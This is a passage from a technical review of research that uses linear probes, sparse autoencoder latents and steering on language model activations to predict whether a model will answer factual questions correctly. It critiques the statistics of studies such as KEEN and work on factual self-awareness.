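| KEEN, whole vocabulary | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| KEEN, residual stream | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Gottesman and Geva also ran Vicuna 7B but left it out because its accuracy was poor and its behaviour inconsistent.

A correlation of 0.6 explains 36% of the variance. The residual-stream probe's predictions are typically off by 0.20 to 0.25, or about one question in five. That is accurate enough to sort subjects roughly into those the model does well on and those it does badly on, but not to predict the share for one person reliably.

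Part of the unexplained variance comes from luck in the choice of questions. Suppose a model could answer half of all possible questions about someone. On five questions picked at random, it would get either at most one or at least four right 37.5% of the time, and no probe that reads only the name could predict which result would occur. If $p$ is the true rate for a subject and $n$ is the number of questions asked, this luck adds $p(1-p)/n$ to the variance of the measured share.

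For Pythia 12B, the published errors suggest that the measured shares have a variance of about 0.08, and the average share is 0.35. With five or six questions per subject, luck would account for roughly 0.03 of the 0.08. Even a perfect estimate of every subject's true rate would then reach a correlation of only

$$r_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08 - 0.03}{0.08}} \approx 0.79$$

KEEN's 0.64 looks considerably better against that ceiling, because KEEN explains about two thirds of the variance that a perfect estimate could explain. This calculation is rough, since the questions in the dataset are not a random sample of all possible questions.

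The mixture of subjects favours KEEN because films and people get different questions, some of which are easier than others. If half of the subjects were films and half were people, and the model's accuracy were 0.2 higher on films on average, a probe that could only tell a film from a person would reach a correlation of about 0.35. That is higher than the correlation for page views in any of the six models. It is unclear how much of KEEN's correlation comes from such differences, and a figure for people alone would help to show this.

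### What the vocabulary version weighs

One version of KEEN partly shows which clues its predictions rely on. It converts the activations into a score for every item in the model's vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did for Joe Montana, and fits its weights to those scores. It predicts as well as the residual-stream version. A smaller version that keeps only the 50 most influential items has a correlation 0.04 to 0.11 lower.

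In the 50-item versions, the items that raise the predicted accuracy include *Senator*, *Players* and *nationality* in Pythia 12B, and *athlet* and *Movie* in Vicuna 13B. The items that lower it are mostly numbers, abbreviations and word fragments, such as *16*, *lys* and *dep*. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the fragments indicate gaps in the model's knowledge, where the activations encode little that is meaningful. The earlier comparison in Phi-2 also found facts for famous scientists and fragments for invented ones.

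But *Movie* and *Players* also indicate what kind of subject is named. For Pythia 12B, high-scoring examples for *Players* include the football club Aston Villa and the baseball film *Moneyball*. A probe that gives weight to *Players* may be estimating how well the model answers questions about sport in general as much as what it has learned about one name.

### Attention, MLPs and model size

The attention and MLP baselines apply the same kind of probe to what the last layer adds to the residual stream. KEEN beats the attention baseline by 0.04 to 0.08. This seems to be mostly because KEEN uses the residual stream itself, which also retains the output of earlier layers. Its choice of depth doesn't explain the gap, since probes on the residual stream of the last three layers do about as well as the standard version.

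The correlation does not clearly increase with model size. It falls from 0.68 to 0.64 between the two Pythia models and from 0.64 to 0.58 between the two Llama models, while GPT-2 XL, with only 1.5 billion parameters, does as well as Vicuna 13B. With 694 test subjects, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so the drop in Llama is just about large enough to be real, but the drop in Pythia may well be due to chance.

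Probe scores aren't directly comparable across model sizes, because each probe predicts its own model's accuracy. The larger Pythia and Llama models also have 5,120 numbers per token instead of 4,096, so their probes had more weights to fit to the same 2,223 subjects. A bigger training set might remove the decline. For probes that read the whole question, *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found the strongest signal in the largest model it tested.

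### Page views as a rival predictor

Fame alone predicts accuracy too weakly to replace a probe. Gottesman and Geva measured fame by the total number of views of each subject's Wikipedia page. Its correlations with accuracy were 0.25 to 0.32, which explain at most about a tenth of the variance.

This comparison probably understates how well page views predict accuracy, because raw view counts are extremely uneven. Suppose five people's pages have 1,000, 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million views, and a model's accuracy on them is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the views, but its correlation with the raw count is only 0.76, because the most famous person dominates the calculation.

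Gottesman and Geva report in a footnote that using thresholded logarithms of the page-view counts raised the correlation for Vicuna's biographies from 0.37 to 0.65, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. They say that KEEN stayed ahead in all other cases, but they don't give those figures. KEEN therefore seems to capture information that page views lack, but with a smaller advantage than the table suggests.

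Page views also describe the person rather than the fact being asked about. *LMEnt* (2025) instead counts how often a PopQA subject and the answer to a question about it occur together in the same chunk of training text. Larger models do better on pairs that share at least 100 chunks, but size makes little difference for pairs that share fewer. A famous person's birthplace can be well documented and their mother barely documented, and neither page views nor a probe at the end of the name can reflect that difference.

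### Biographies

The paper's only test limited to people uses biographies instead of short questions. The target is FActScore, the share of separate claims in a generated biography that the person's Wikipedia page supports. In Pythia 12B's biography of Washington, about 26 of 35 claims are supported, for a score of 0.74. One correct claim is that he was a military man, and one wrong claim is that he attended the College of William and Mary.

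| Correlation with FActScore | Pythia 12B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Page views (raw) | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Last layer's MLP output | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Last layer's attention output | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| KEEN, residual stream | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| KEEN trained on questions, tested on biographies | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These correlations are somewhat higher than the ones for questions. An average over 35 claims is steadier than one over five questions, which may explain some of the increase. But KEEN no longer outperforms the attention baseline.

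The sample is also small. The dataset lists 500 people, so a test set of one fifth would have 100, but the p-value for Vicuna's 0.66 fits a test set of only about 40. At that size, the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.81. The biography results confirm that a probe at the end of a person's name can predict accuracy, but they can't establish that it works better for people than for films.

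The last row of the table is the more interesting result. Gottesman and Geva took the probes trained on short questions about all kinds of subjects and applied them to the biographies without retraining. Only one subject appeared in both sets. The correlations held up at 0.60 and 0.62, so the probe can't merely have learned which kinds of subject get easy questions. (The paper describes this test as covering all 500 people, but again the p-value for Vicuna fits about 40.)

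A probe trained on questions transfers to biographies better in its ranking of names than in the scores it predicts. For Pythia 12B, its mean squared error is 0.074, compared with 0.014 for a probe trained on biographies, or typical errors of 0.27 and 0.12. Correlation, like AUROC, does not change when every score shifts by the same amount, so anyone using the question-trained probe to decide when a biography needs checking would have to recalibrate it first.

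### Scores near the middle, and hedging

KEEN's predictions are less spread out than the true shares. They are too high for subjects the model does badly on and too low for those it does well on. Gottesman and Geva suggest that capturing the full spread may require more complex predictors.

Any predictor fitted to minimise squared error produces clustered scores when it is uncertain, so the clustering by itself is not evidence for that. If such a predictor's scores have correlation $r$ with true accuracy, its average score rises by only $r^2$ for every unit of true accuracy. For Pythia 12B, with a correlation of 0.64 and an average accuracy of 0.35, subjects for which the model gets every answer right would score about 0.62 on average, and subjects for which it gets every answer wrong would score about 0.21. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore miss many of the subjects for which the model gets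 every answer right.

The average score also falls as models hedge more. Gottesman and Geva searched the answers of Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "could you provide more information", and grouped subjects by how often these occurred. They take the result as a sign that models may hedge based on features similar to those KEEN uses.

That may be so, but some of the link follows from the scoring. A hedged answer usually doesn't contain the correct answer, so it counts as wrong. If a model hedges on half of the questions about someone, its accuracy can hardly exceed 0.5, and a probe that predicts accuracy should give that person a lower score whatever causes the hedging. It would be more informative to compare the scores of people the model hedged on with those of people on whom it made just as many plain errors. Pythia is also a base model that was not trained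 to decline questions, so some of its "hedges" may only imitate online forum posts.

### Teaching a model about one subject

If the score reflects what a model has learned, it should rise when the model learns more. To test this, Gottesman and Geva picked 20 subjects from the test set and used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B separately on paragraphs from each subject's Wikipedia page. Each run changed less than 0.5% of the parameters. They scored the fine-tuned models with the original probe, without retraining it.

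Accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the KEEN score rose by 0.18. The scores of 256 other subjects stayed about the same, so the increase isn't a general drift in the activations. The similar size of the two increases is encouraging, but they are averages over only 20 subjects and don't show that accuracy and the KEEN score rise together for each subject.

The test also doesn't separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of repeated exposure to the name. Each run made 100 passes over its paragraphs, so the model was trained on the name many times along with the facts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that extra passes over the same examples shift a name's activations even when the number of facts stays fixed. Fine-tuning on text that repeats a name but gives no useful information about the person would show how much of the 0.18 comes from repetition.

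After fine-tuning on one subject, the model answered fewer questions correctly about the other 256, but the scores for those subjects didn't fall. In one of these runs, accuracy for Alexander the Great dropped from 0.60 to 0.36, while the score rose from 0.56 to 0.59.

Gottesman and Geva suspected that the information was still present at the name but that later layers had stopped using it. They selected 85 subjects whose accuracy had fallen, from 0.50 to 0.24 on average, but whose score had not. They then copied the activations at the subject's tokens from layers 20 to 23 of the fine-tuned model into layer 30, which bypasses most of the upper layers. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost to its original level. Running the upper part of the original model on the fine-tuned activations also restored accuracy.

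The experiment supports their explanation, but the scoring was generous. Each question got four attempts, because it counted as correct if copying from any one of the four layers produced the right answer. They also chose the 85 subjects because accuracy had fallen, and some of those falls would have reversed by chance. The unmodified model's accuracy with four attempts per question would be a fairer baseline than its ordinary accuracy.

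If the explanation is right, the score reflects what the model has stored about a subject more than the answers it will give. Before fine-tuning, the two match closely enough for the score to predict accuracy, but fine-tuning can make them diverge. A developer who fine-tunes a model would need to check the probe against new answers from the fine-tuned model before trusting it.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have rerun KEEN on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is Brzezinka's follow-up study of Polish names, which cites KEEN as its nearest precedent, but its probe isn't trained to predict accuracy.

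Brzezinka sampled five answers for each of 240 real people and cities. Bielik 11B's share of correct answers rises from 6% in the tier with the fewest page views to 68% in the tier with the most. In that top tier, PLLuM 12B reaches 43%, Qwen3 14B reaches 16%, and Gemma 4 12B gets 25% right when it doesn't decline to answer. Page views can therefore predict accuracy well for one model but poorly for another trained on less text about the same people.

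The familiarity score helped predict errors even after the analysis accounted for page views and type of subject (p = 0.013 for Bielik 11B and p < 0.001 for Qwen3 14B). This agrees with KEEN's advantage over page views. The result is notable for Qwen3, whose scores hardly followed popularity, but the p-values don't measure how large the improvement is.

A direct rerun would take fairly little work. Gottesman and Geva released their code and data, and their slowest probe took half an hour to train. Most of the work would be collecting a new model's answers to about 19,000 questions. Current models probably answer many of the original questions correctly, which would leave less variation to predict, so the subjects should also include many more people, with enough questions about each to reduce the noise.

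## Predicting whether one particular question will be answered correctly

If a model has learned a footballer's club but not their birthplace, KEEN still gives the same score to a question about either one, no matter how well its scores correlate with overall accuracy.

Language models often know some facts about a subject but not others. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych tested Gemma 2 2B on several facts about each of 3,669 players, films, cities and songs, and found such partial knowledge for 1,865 of them (51%). The researchers therefore trained linear probes to predict whether a model will recall one particular fact, using its activations after it has read the whole question.

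### Labelling a single fact

Their prompts put the relation, meaning the kind of fact requested, before the name, as in "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is". Every prompt ends in "is", and the probe reads the residual stream at that token. The researchers dropped other versions, such as "The player Youri Djorkaeff was born in the city of", because their last words varied with the relation and introduced spurious correlations. A probe could, for example, have recognised the relation from the last word and learned which relations are easy.

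For players, the relations are birthplace, birth date, position and nationality. The model generates as many tokens as the correct answer contains. A correct token counts as known if it is among the model's 500 most likely tokens at that point, and as forgotten if it ranks in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. A fact counts as known if more of its tokens are known than forgotten, and as forgotten if more are forgotten than known.

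This rule avoids the errors of string matching, but it is a loose test of knowledge. There are only about 200 countries, so a player's true nationality can be in the top 500 along with every wrong one. The rule also labels half of all the facts "forgotten", which is puzzling because the right answer should rarely fall in the bottom 30%. Even a wrong city is a more plausible birthplace than most of the roughly 256,000 items in Gemma's vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 12B have the same number of labelled facts (14,648), so the rule doesn't seem to have excluded facts that fall between the two bands. Many "forgotten" facts may just be those outside the top 500. The probe therefore predicts whether the right answer is among the model's candidates, which is not quite the same as whether the model will give it.

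### How much a name alone could explain

| Model | Test AUROC | Test accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.896 | 0.820 | 0.509 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.903 | 0.829 | 0.564 | 0.265 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |

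The Gemma probes reach an AUROC of about 0.90, but a probe could score nearly as high without using any information about the question. In a hypothetical set of 100 people with four questions each, the model answers all four correctly for 25 people, none for another 25, and exactly two for each of the remaining 50. A score based only on which group a person belongs to would reach an AUROC of 0.875. It would rank every correctly answered question above every incorrectly answered one, except when both were about people in the group of 50, where it would do no better than chance.

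As with KEEN, the mixture of entity types also makes prediction easier. Based on the published counts, a predictor given only the subject's type (film, city, song or player) would have an AUROC of 0.67. The paper doesn't report an AUROC for players alone.

Comparing only questions about the same person would show whether the probe uses the question. Suppose a model recalls a player's position and nationality but not the birthplace or birth date, and the probe scores these four facts 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. The recalled fact has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC within this person is 0.75. A score based only on the name would be the same for all four facts, giving an AUROC of 0.5. Some of the improvement over 0.5 could still come from the relation, since a nationality is easier to get right than a birth date for almost anyone. The baseline should therefore be the model's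 average accuracy on each relation. Tamoyan and colleagues don't report this comparison, although their 1,865 partly known entities would suit it.

### The gain that grows with model size

Tamoyan and colleagues found that the probe's gain over the baseline grows steadily with model size in Pythia, and concluded that larger models develop more robust representations. But the probe's accuracy falls from 0.831 to 0.794 between the 1.4B and 12B models. The gain grows only because the baseline falls faster, from 0.803 to 0.674. About 80% of the facts are classed as forgotten for the 1.4B model, so always answering "forgotten" is hard to beat. That share is smaller for the 12B model, which leaves the probe more room to improve on that answer.

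A short calculation shows how much growth to expect from this alone. If the scores of known and forgotten facts follow two bell curves of equal width, with means $d$ standard deviations apart, and a share $\pi$ of the facts is known, then the best possible accuracy is

$$(1-\pi)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)+\pi\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}-\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)$$

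where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.845 corresponds to $d \approx 1.44$. With that value fixed for all three larger Pythia models, the expected gains are 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12. The reported gains are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.12. A signal that doesn't improve at all between 1.4 and 12 billion parameters would therefore produce almost exactly the published trend.

AUROC doesn't depend on the balance between known and forgotten facts, and it is flat from 1.4B parameters upwards. It is lower at the bottom of the range, where the 70M model scores 0.551, barely above guessing. The two Gemma models also have nearly equal AUROCs, even though the smaller one has the larger gain.

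### When the signal appears

In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rises sharply through the first layers, levels off around layer 5 of 26 (a relative depth of about 0.2) and declines slightly in the last three. In Pythia 12B, it rises more slowly through the network. Galeone and colleagues' probe also began to separate real from invented things perfectly at layer 5 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

This is probably too early for the probe to be detecting the answer. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the vector at the last prompt token from one prompt into another, layer by layer, and checked whether the output changed. When the prompts differed in relation, such as the capital and the language of France, the copied relation began to determine the output at 21% to 44% of the depth, depending on the model. When they differed in subject, such as the capitals of France and Japan, the copied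 answer did so only at 63% to 89%. Copying at the subject's own token worked from the earliest layers.

Agarwal tested Llama, Qwen and Phi-2 on countries, verbs and chemical symbols, so the exact figures may not apply to people or to Gemma. A probe can also pick up information before that information controls the output. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a probe at layer 5 combines the relation or entity type with the name's familiarity, instead of detecting that the model has found a particular birthplace.

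Tamoyan and colleagues probed versions of Pythia 1.4B saved every 5,000 steps, from 0 to 143,000, to see when the signal develops in training. The probe did no better than the baseline on the untrained network. Its accuracy on the training facts then rose quickly and levelled off, while its accuracy on the test facts improved more gradually. Middle layers did best on the training facts and upper layers on the test facts.

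The researchers conclude that the signal emerges early and soon saturates. Their evidence for the timing is weak because even the finished 1.4B model beats its baseline by only 0.028, so the curve has little room to rise. AUROC would have been a better measure. The plot also uses the same baseline at every training step, which suggests that the labels came from one version of the model, presumably the finished one. If so, the early points measure how well an unfinished model's activations predict what the finished model will know.

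### Small changes to the prompt

Tamoyan and colleagues then kept the Gemma 2 2B probes fixed and changed the test prompts:

| Change to the prompt | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.896 | 0.820 |
| Name in single quotation marks | 0.882 | 0.802 |
| Name in double quotation marks | 0.877 | 0.797 |
| Unrelated sentence about a cat first | 0.871 | 0.791 |
| Same request first, as a question | 0.856 | 0.756 |
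| Facts about other entities first | 0.845 | 0.753 |
| Other facts about the same entity first | 0.771 | 0.650 |

Accuracy falls more than AUROC does in every row. The changes therefore shift the scores as well as reorder them, so a new threshold would recover part of the loss.

The biggest drop comes from stating other facts about the same entity, such as a film's release year before the request for its director. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that the extra text dilutes the signal, but facts about other entities also add text and cause a much smaller drop. A more specific explanation is that a stated fact makes an unfamiliar name look familiar without supplying the fact requested. That would cause errors in a probe that relies mainly on familiarity. The effect could matter in practice, because conversations about a person usually mention facts about them before the next question.

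### Single latents against full probes

The same paper also compares the separation scores of linear probes and sparse-autoencoder latents on known and forgotten facts, using the same Gemma activations. In Gemma 2 2B, scores for the best known-fact latents peak between about layers 6 and 14, while those for the best forgotten-fact latents are lower and more variable. The probes follow a similar curve, so both methods find the signal at similar depths. However, the paper reports no AUROC for the latents, so it doesn't show that the two methods predict equally well.

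In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on 113 classification tasks, using Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token. The tasks include whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a historical figure was a politician. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents that differed most between the two classes. They compared this with methods that used the original activations, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks.

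To avoid selecting methods with hindsight, they chose the method for each task on validation data and only then measured its test AUROC. Latents scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them among the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. The latents also did not help overall when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, where a ready-made set of concepts might have helped most. On eight test sets with altered prompts, some of which changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, the latents often generalised worse than plain logistic regression. The main results also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

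One possible reason is that an autoencoder discards information that a probe on the original activations can use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder's reconstruction of layer 20 in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had a normalised squared error of 0.21.

The same study also gives a reason not to interpret a probe through the latents it relies on: probes with similar training accuracy can appear to rely on almost entirely different ones. The researchers trained logistic probes to classify true and false statements with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. All had training accuracies between 0.98 and 1.00, but the 30 most important latents for the unpenalised probe and for the most heavily penalised one had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical lists.

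*HalluSAE* (2026), by contrast, reports that an error detector built on about 131,000 latents outperforms its baselines. It attributes this partly to latents separating concepts that ordinary activations mix together. It also describes latents as more robust to a change of domain, which conflicts with what Kantamneni and colleagues found.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, adapted the *HalluSAE* method to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models. The latents predicted errors, but 95.5% of those the detector used failed a check for artefacts, such as firing mainly when the correct option was labelled A. The check ranks latents on four kinds of artefact and fails any in the top fifth on at least one. If the four rankings were independent, 59% of randomly chosen latents would fail, since $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$. That makes 59%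 a fairer comparison than zero, though the result is still a serious concern. Open questions have no option letters, so an artefact tied to those letters can't explain results on birthplaces or birth dates.

The evidence favours a plain probe on the original activations over latents for predicting whether a question will be answered correctly. Latents are still useful for finding a signal without training on labels and for checking what that signal responds to.

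### From trivia to years of birth

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested question-level probes on real answers, using six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Their probe is simpler than most. They average the activations at the end of the questions a model answers correctly ($\mu_{correct}$), do the same for the questions it gets wrong ($\mu_{wrong}$), and take the difference as the direction. A new activation $h$ gets the score

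$$s(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{correct}-\mu_{wrong}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. They chose the layer on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia, and trained the direction on other TriviaQA questions. Then they applied it unchanged to narrower subjects. One set is entirely about people, with 16,000 questions such as "What year was Thabo Mbeki (politician from South Africa) born?"

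| Model | Best layer (relative depth) | Trivia, AUROC | Birth years, AUROC | Birth years, from question text only | Birth years, from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 (0.44) | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 (0.95) | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 (0.79) | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.723 | 0.637 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 (0.69) | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.709 | 0.605 |
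| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 (0.50) | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 (0.50) | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.500 |

A direction learned from general trivia thus carries over to birth years, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.83. The text-only column comes from a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the question made by a separate OpenAI model, so it has no access to the answering model's activations. For the last column, the researchers asked each model how confident it was. The probe beats the better of these two baselines in every model, by 6 to 12 points. (The paper's text puts the advantage at 10 to 22 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

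On trivia, the text-only predictor beats the probe in five of the six models. A non-linear version based on decision trees beats it in all six, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90, so a classifier can learn a lot about which trivia questions are hard from their wording. But this knowledge transfers poorly to birth years, where the non-linear version's AUROC falls to between 0.52 and 0.62. The probe generalises better. It is also at a disadvantage on trivia because it uses a difference of two averages, which is about the weakest linear probe. Logistic regression on the activations would be a fairer comparison with logistic regression on the text.

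The probes do poorly in the early layers and level off around the middle, later than in Gemma 2 2B. One reason may be that trivia questions often describe a person or thing instead of naming it, so the model has to work out who or what is meant. The exact best layer is less informative than this overall pattern. In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 is best for trivia and layer 40 for Olympic medals, but using layer 40 raises the AUROC on medals only from 0.772 to 0.794.

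Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the largest model has the strongest signal. This holds for trivia and medals, but on birth years the 70B model ranks fifth of six, just behind the 8B Llama. Differences between model families are at least as large as any effect of size. Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B, which are nearly the same size and come from the same company, differ by 0.08.

The ranking of questions transfers much better than the cut-off. In Mistral 7B, the trivia direction has an AUROC of 0.760 on birth years, but a cut-off chosen on trivia classifies only 52% of the answers correctly. Fitting both the direction and the cut-off to birth years raises this to 72%. Before relying on the probe, a user would need some labelled questions of the kind they want to predict, though perhaps not many. In the trivia experiments, 160 questions were enough for a direction that worked fairly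 well, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540.

The birth-year results still don't show that the question predicts correctness any better than the name alone. Every question in the set asks for the same fact, and each appears to ask it about a different person. Only the name and the short description after it vary, so the probe could succeed by scoring the person rather than the question. The most extreme examples in Mistral 7B seem to fit this explanation. The correct answers with the highest scores are for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and A. A. Milne also scores very high, although the model gets his birth year wrong by ten years. When the models answered "I don't know", which counted as wrong, the scores tended to be at the bottom of the range, below those for other wrong answers.

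### A reasoning model with two wrong answers

A linear probe may miss information that a more flexible one could read. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared logistic regression, which is linear, with a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Both used the model's activations from before it started its answer to predict whether it would solve mathematics and coding problems. The study didn't include factual questions, so its results bear only indirectly on questions about people.

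Their most striking result concerns GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. As the effort rises from low to high, the linear probe's average AUROC on mathematics drops from 0.78 to 0.64, while the neural network's only falls from 0.79 to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that extended reasoning makes the success signal less linear but leaves it partly recoverable. The results for the individual test sets point to a different explanation:

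| Test set | Problems | Linear, low effort | Linear, high effort | Neural network, low effort | Neural network, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.763 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.769 | 0.858 |

The whole advantage of the neural network at high effort comes from AIME 2025, a contest with 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them (93.3%), so AUROC here compares 28 solved problems with two unsolved ones, or 56 pairs. The linear probe orders 21 of these pairs correctly and the neural network 48. Under chance, an AUROC from groups this small has a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the gap depends on where each method happens to rank the two unsolved problems.

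Without AIME, the linear probe's average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77 and the neural network's from 0.80 to 0.72. The linear probe does better on both large test sets at both levels of effort. It also does better at high effort in a further test on how often the model solves each problem in a set from American school competitions, with a rank correlation of 0.40 against 0.11.

Somewhat better evidence suggests that training a model to reason weakens the linear signal. On MATH, the probe reaches 0.838 for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and 0.739 for the version distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model. But in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, a 32B Qwen distilled in the same way had the highest AUROC on birth years. They didn't prompt that model to reason, so the two results don't directly conflict. A reasoning model can also recall or check facts after the probe is applied,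 which could make a prediction from the question alone less accurate.

The best layers were mostly in the middle or upper half of the models, as they were for trivia. In GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, the best layer for MATH was 15 of 24. Probes trained on MATH also transferred reasonably well to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 in six of seven model settings. The direction learned from trivia reached only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. Success on trivia and success on math both seem to be linearly readable, but a probe trained on one is of little use for predicting the other.

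### Wrong answers about people the model knows

The type of fact requested also affects how a model fails. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on questions about invented subjects across 15 relations. It found that models were more likely to make up an answer when the relation was one for which a single linear map takes the subject's vector to the answer's vector fairly accurately. The same property predicted whether a wrong answer about a known subject would be of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace. A probe can take the relation into account only if its input reflects the question as well as the name.

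Errors about familiar people are the hardest to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago. The model can acceptably complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", but the same association can lead it to give "Chicago" as the city where he was born, which is wrong. To find such errors in Llama 3 8B, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the last token and measured how much the predicted answer changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if it changed by more than the average for correct answers.

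Existing detectors separated correct answers from unassociated errors with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but from associated errors with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69. A high overall score can hide this weakness because associated errors were only 16% of all errors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated errors would average about 0.85. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, associated errors were 29% of errors, and the same detector would average about 0.81.

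## Whether the model uses the signal that probes read

A probe can separate known from unknown names perfectly by reading a signal that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model declines to answer whenever it fails to retrieve a fact about the person. Unfamiliar names would still produce a signal at the name's last token, and a probe would detect it, but erasing the signal wouldn't change any of the model's answers.

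Researchers can test whether a model relies on a direction by steering with it or removing it, but both tests can mislead. Steering shows that behaviour is sensitive to the direction, but a large push can create activations that no real prompt would produce. Removal tests dependence more directly, but it can miss a real dependence. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of chat models, gives two reasons. Other latents may carry the same information and make up for the missing one, and the model may also read that information at other tokens.

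### Steering refusals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base version of Gemma 2 2B but tested them on the chat version, which Google trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information". Then they asked again while adding a latent's direction $d$ to the residual stream, both at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn:

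$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

They set the strength $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, so the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself.

The unknown latent made the model refuse almost every question about all four types of entity, including players. The known latent lowered refusals only slightly. In one example, the unknown latent made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, and in another, the known latent made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

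The model's answers do not change smoothly as steering strength increases. When asked where Leo Barnhorst was born, it answers Berlin without steering and only "Germany" at a strength of 100. At 200 and 300, it answers that it has no access to such information. At 500, which is within the range the researchers used, it calls him a professional soccer player, and from 800 it changes his surname to Barnhart.

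To remove the unknown latent's direction, they edited every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along $d$ (here a row vector of length 1):

$$W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d$$

Refusals fell sharply. As a control for steering, the researchers added ten random latents at the same layer and strength, and plotted the average refusal rate next to the main results. They describe no such control for removal, so part of the drop in refusals could come from general damage to the model.

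The effects were weaker in the two larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown latent raised refusals and removing it lowered them, but adding the known latent did not reduce refusals. In Vicentino's replication in Qwen3.6-27B, steering with a single latent did not make the model better calibrated.

### Attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for how the latents could affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in the upper layers carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, a head in layer 20 promotes *NBA*, *basketball* and *Clippers*. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

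Steering with the unknown latent at the last name token lowered that attention, even for known names, and steering with the known latent raised it. The researchers compared each latent with ten random ones on 100 prompts. The table gives the number of those ten comparisons in which the chosen latent changed average attention significantly more in the expected direction:

| Model | Known latent raises attention | Unknown latent lowers attention |
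|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B. That model's second-best unknown latent passed 9 of the 10 comparisons, so the failure may be specific to one latent.

If the effect occurs in ordinary use, familiarity would influence both whether the model refuses and how much it retrieves about the person, because a model retrieves less when it attends less to the name. The latents also slightly changed the model's answer when it was asked whether it was sure it knew an entity. Gemma 2 2B leans towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, and the known latent pushed it further towards "Yes".

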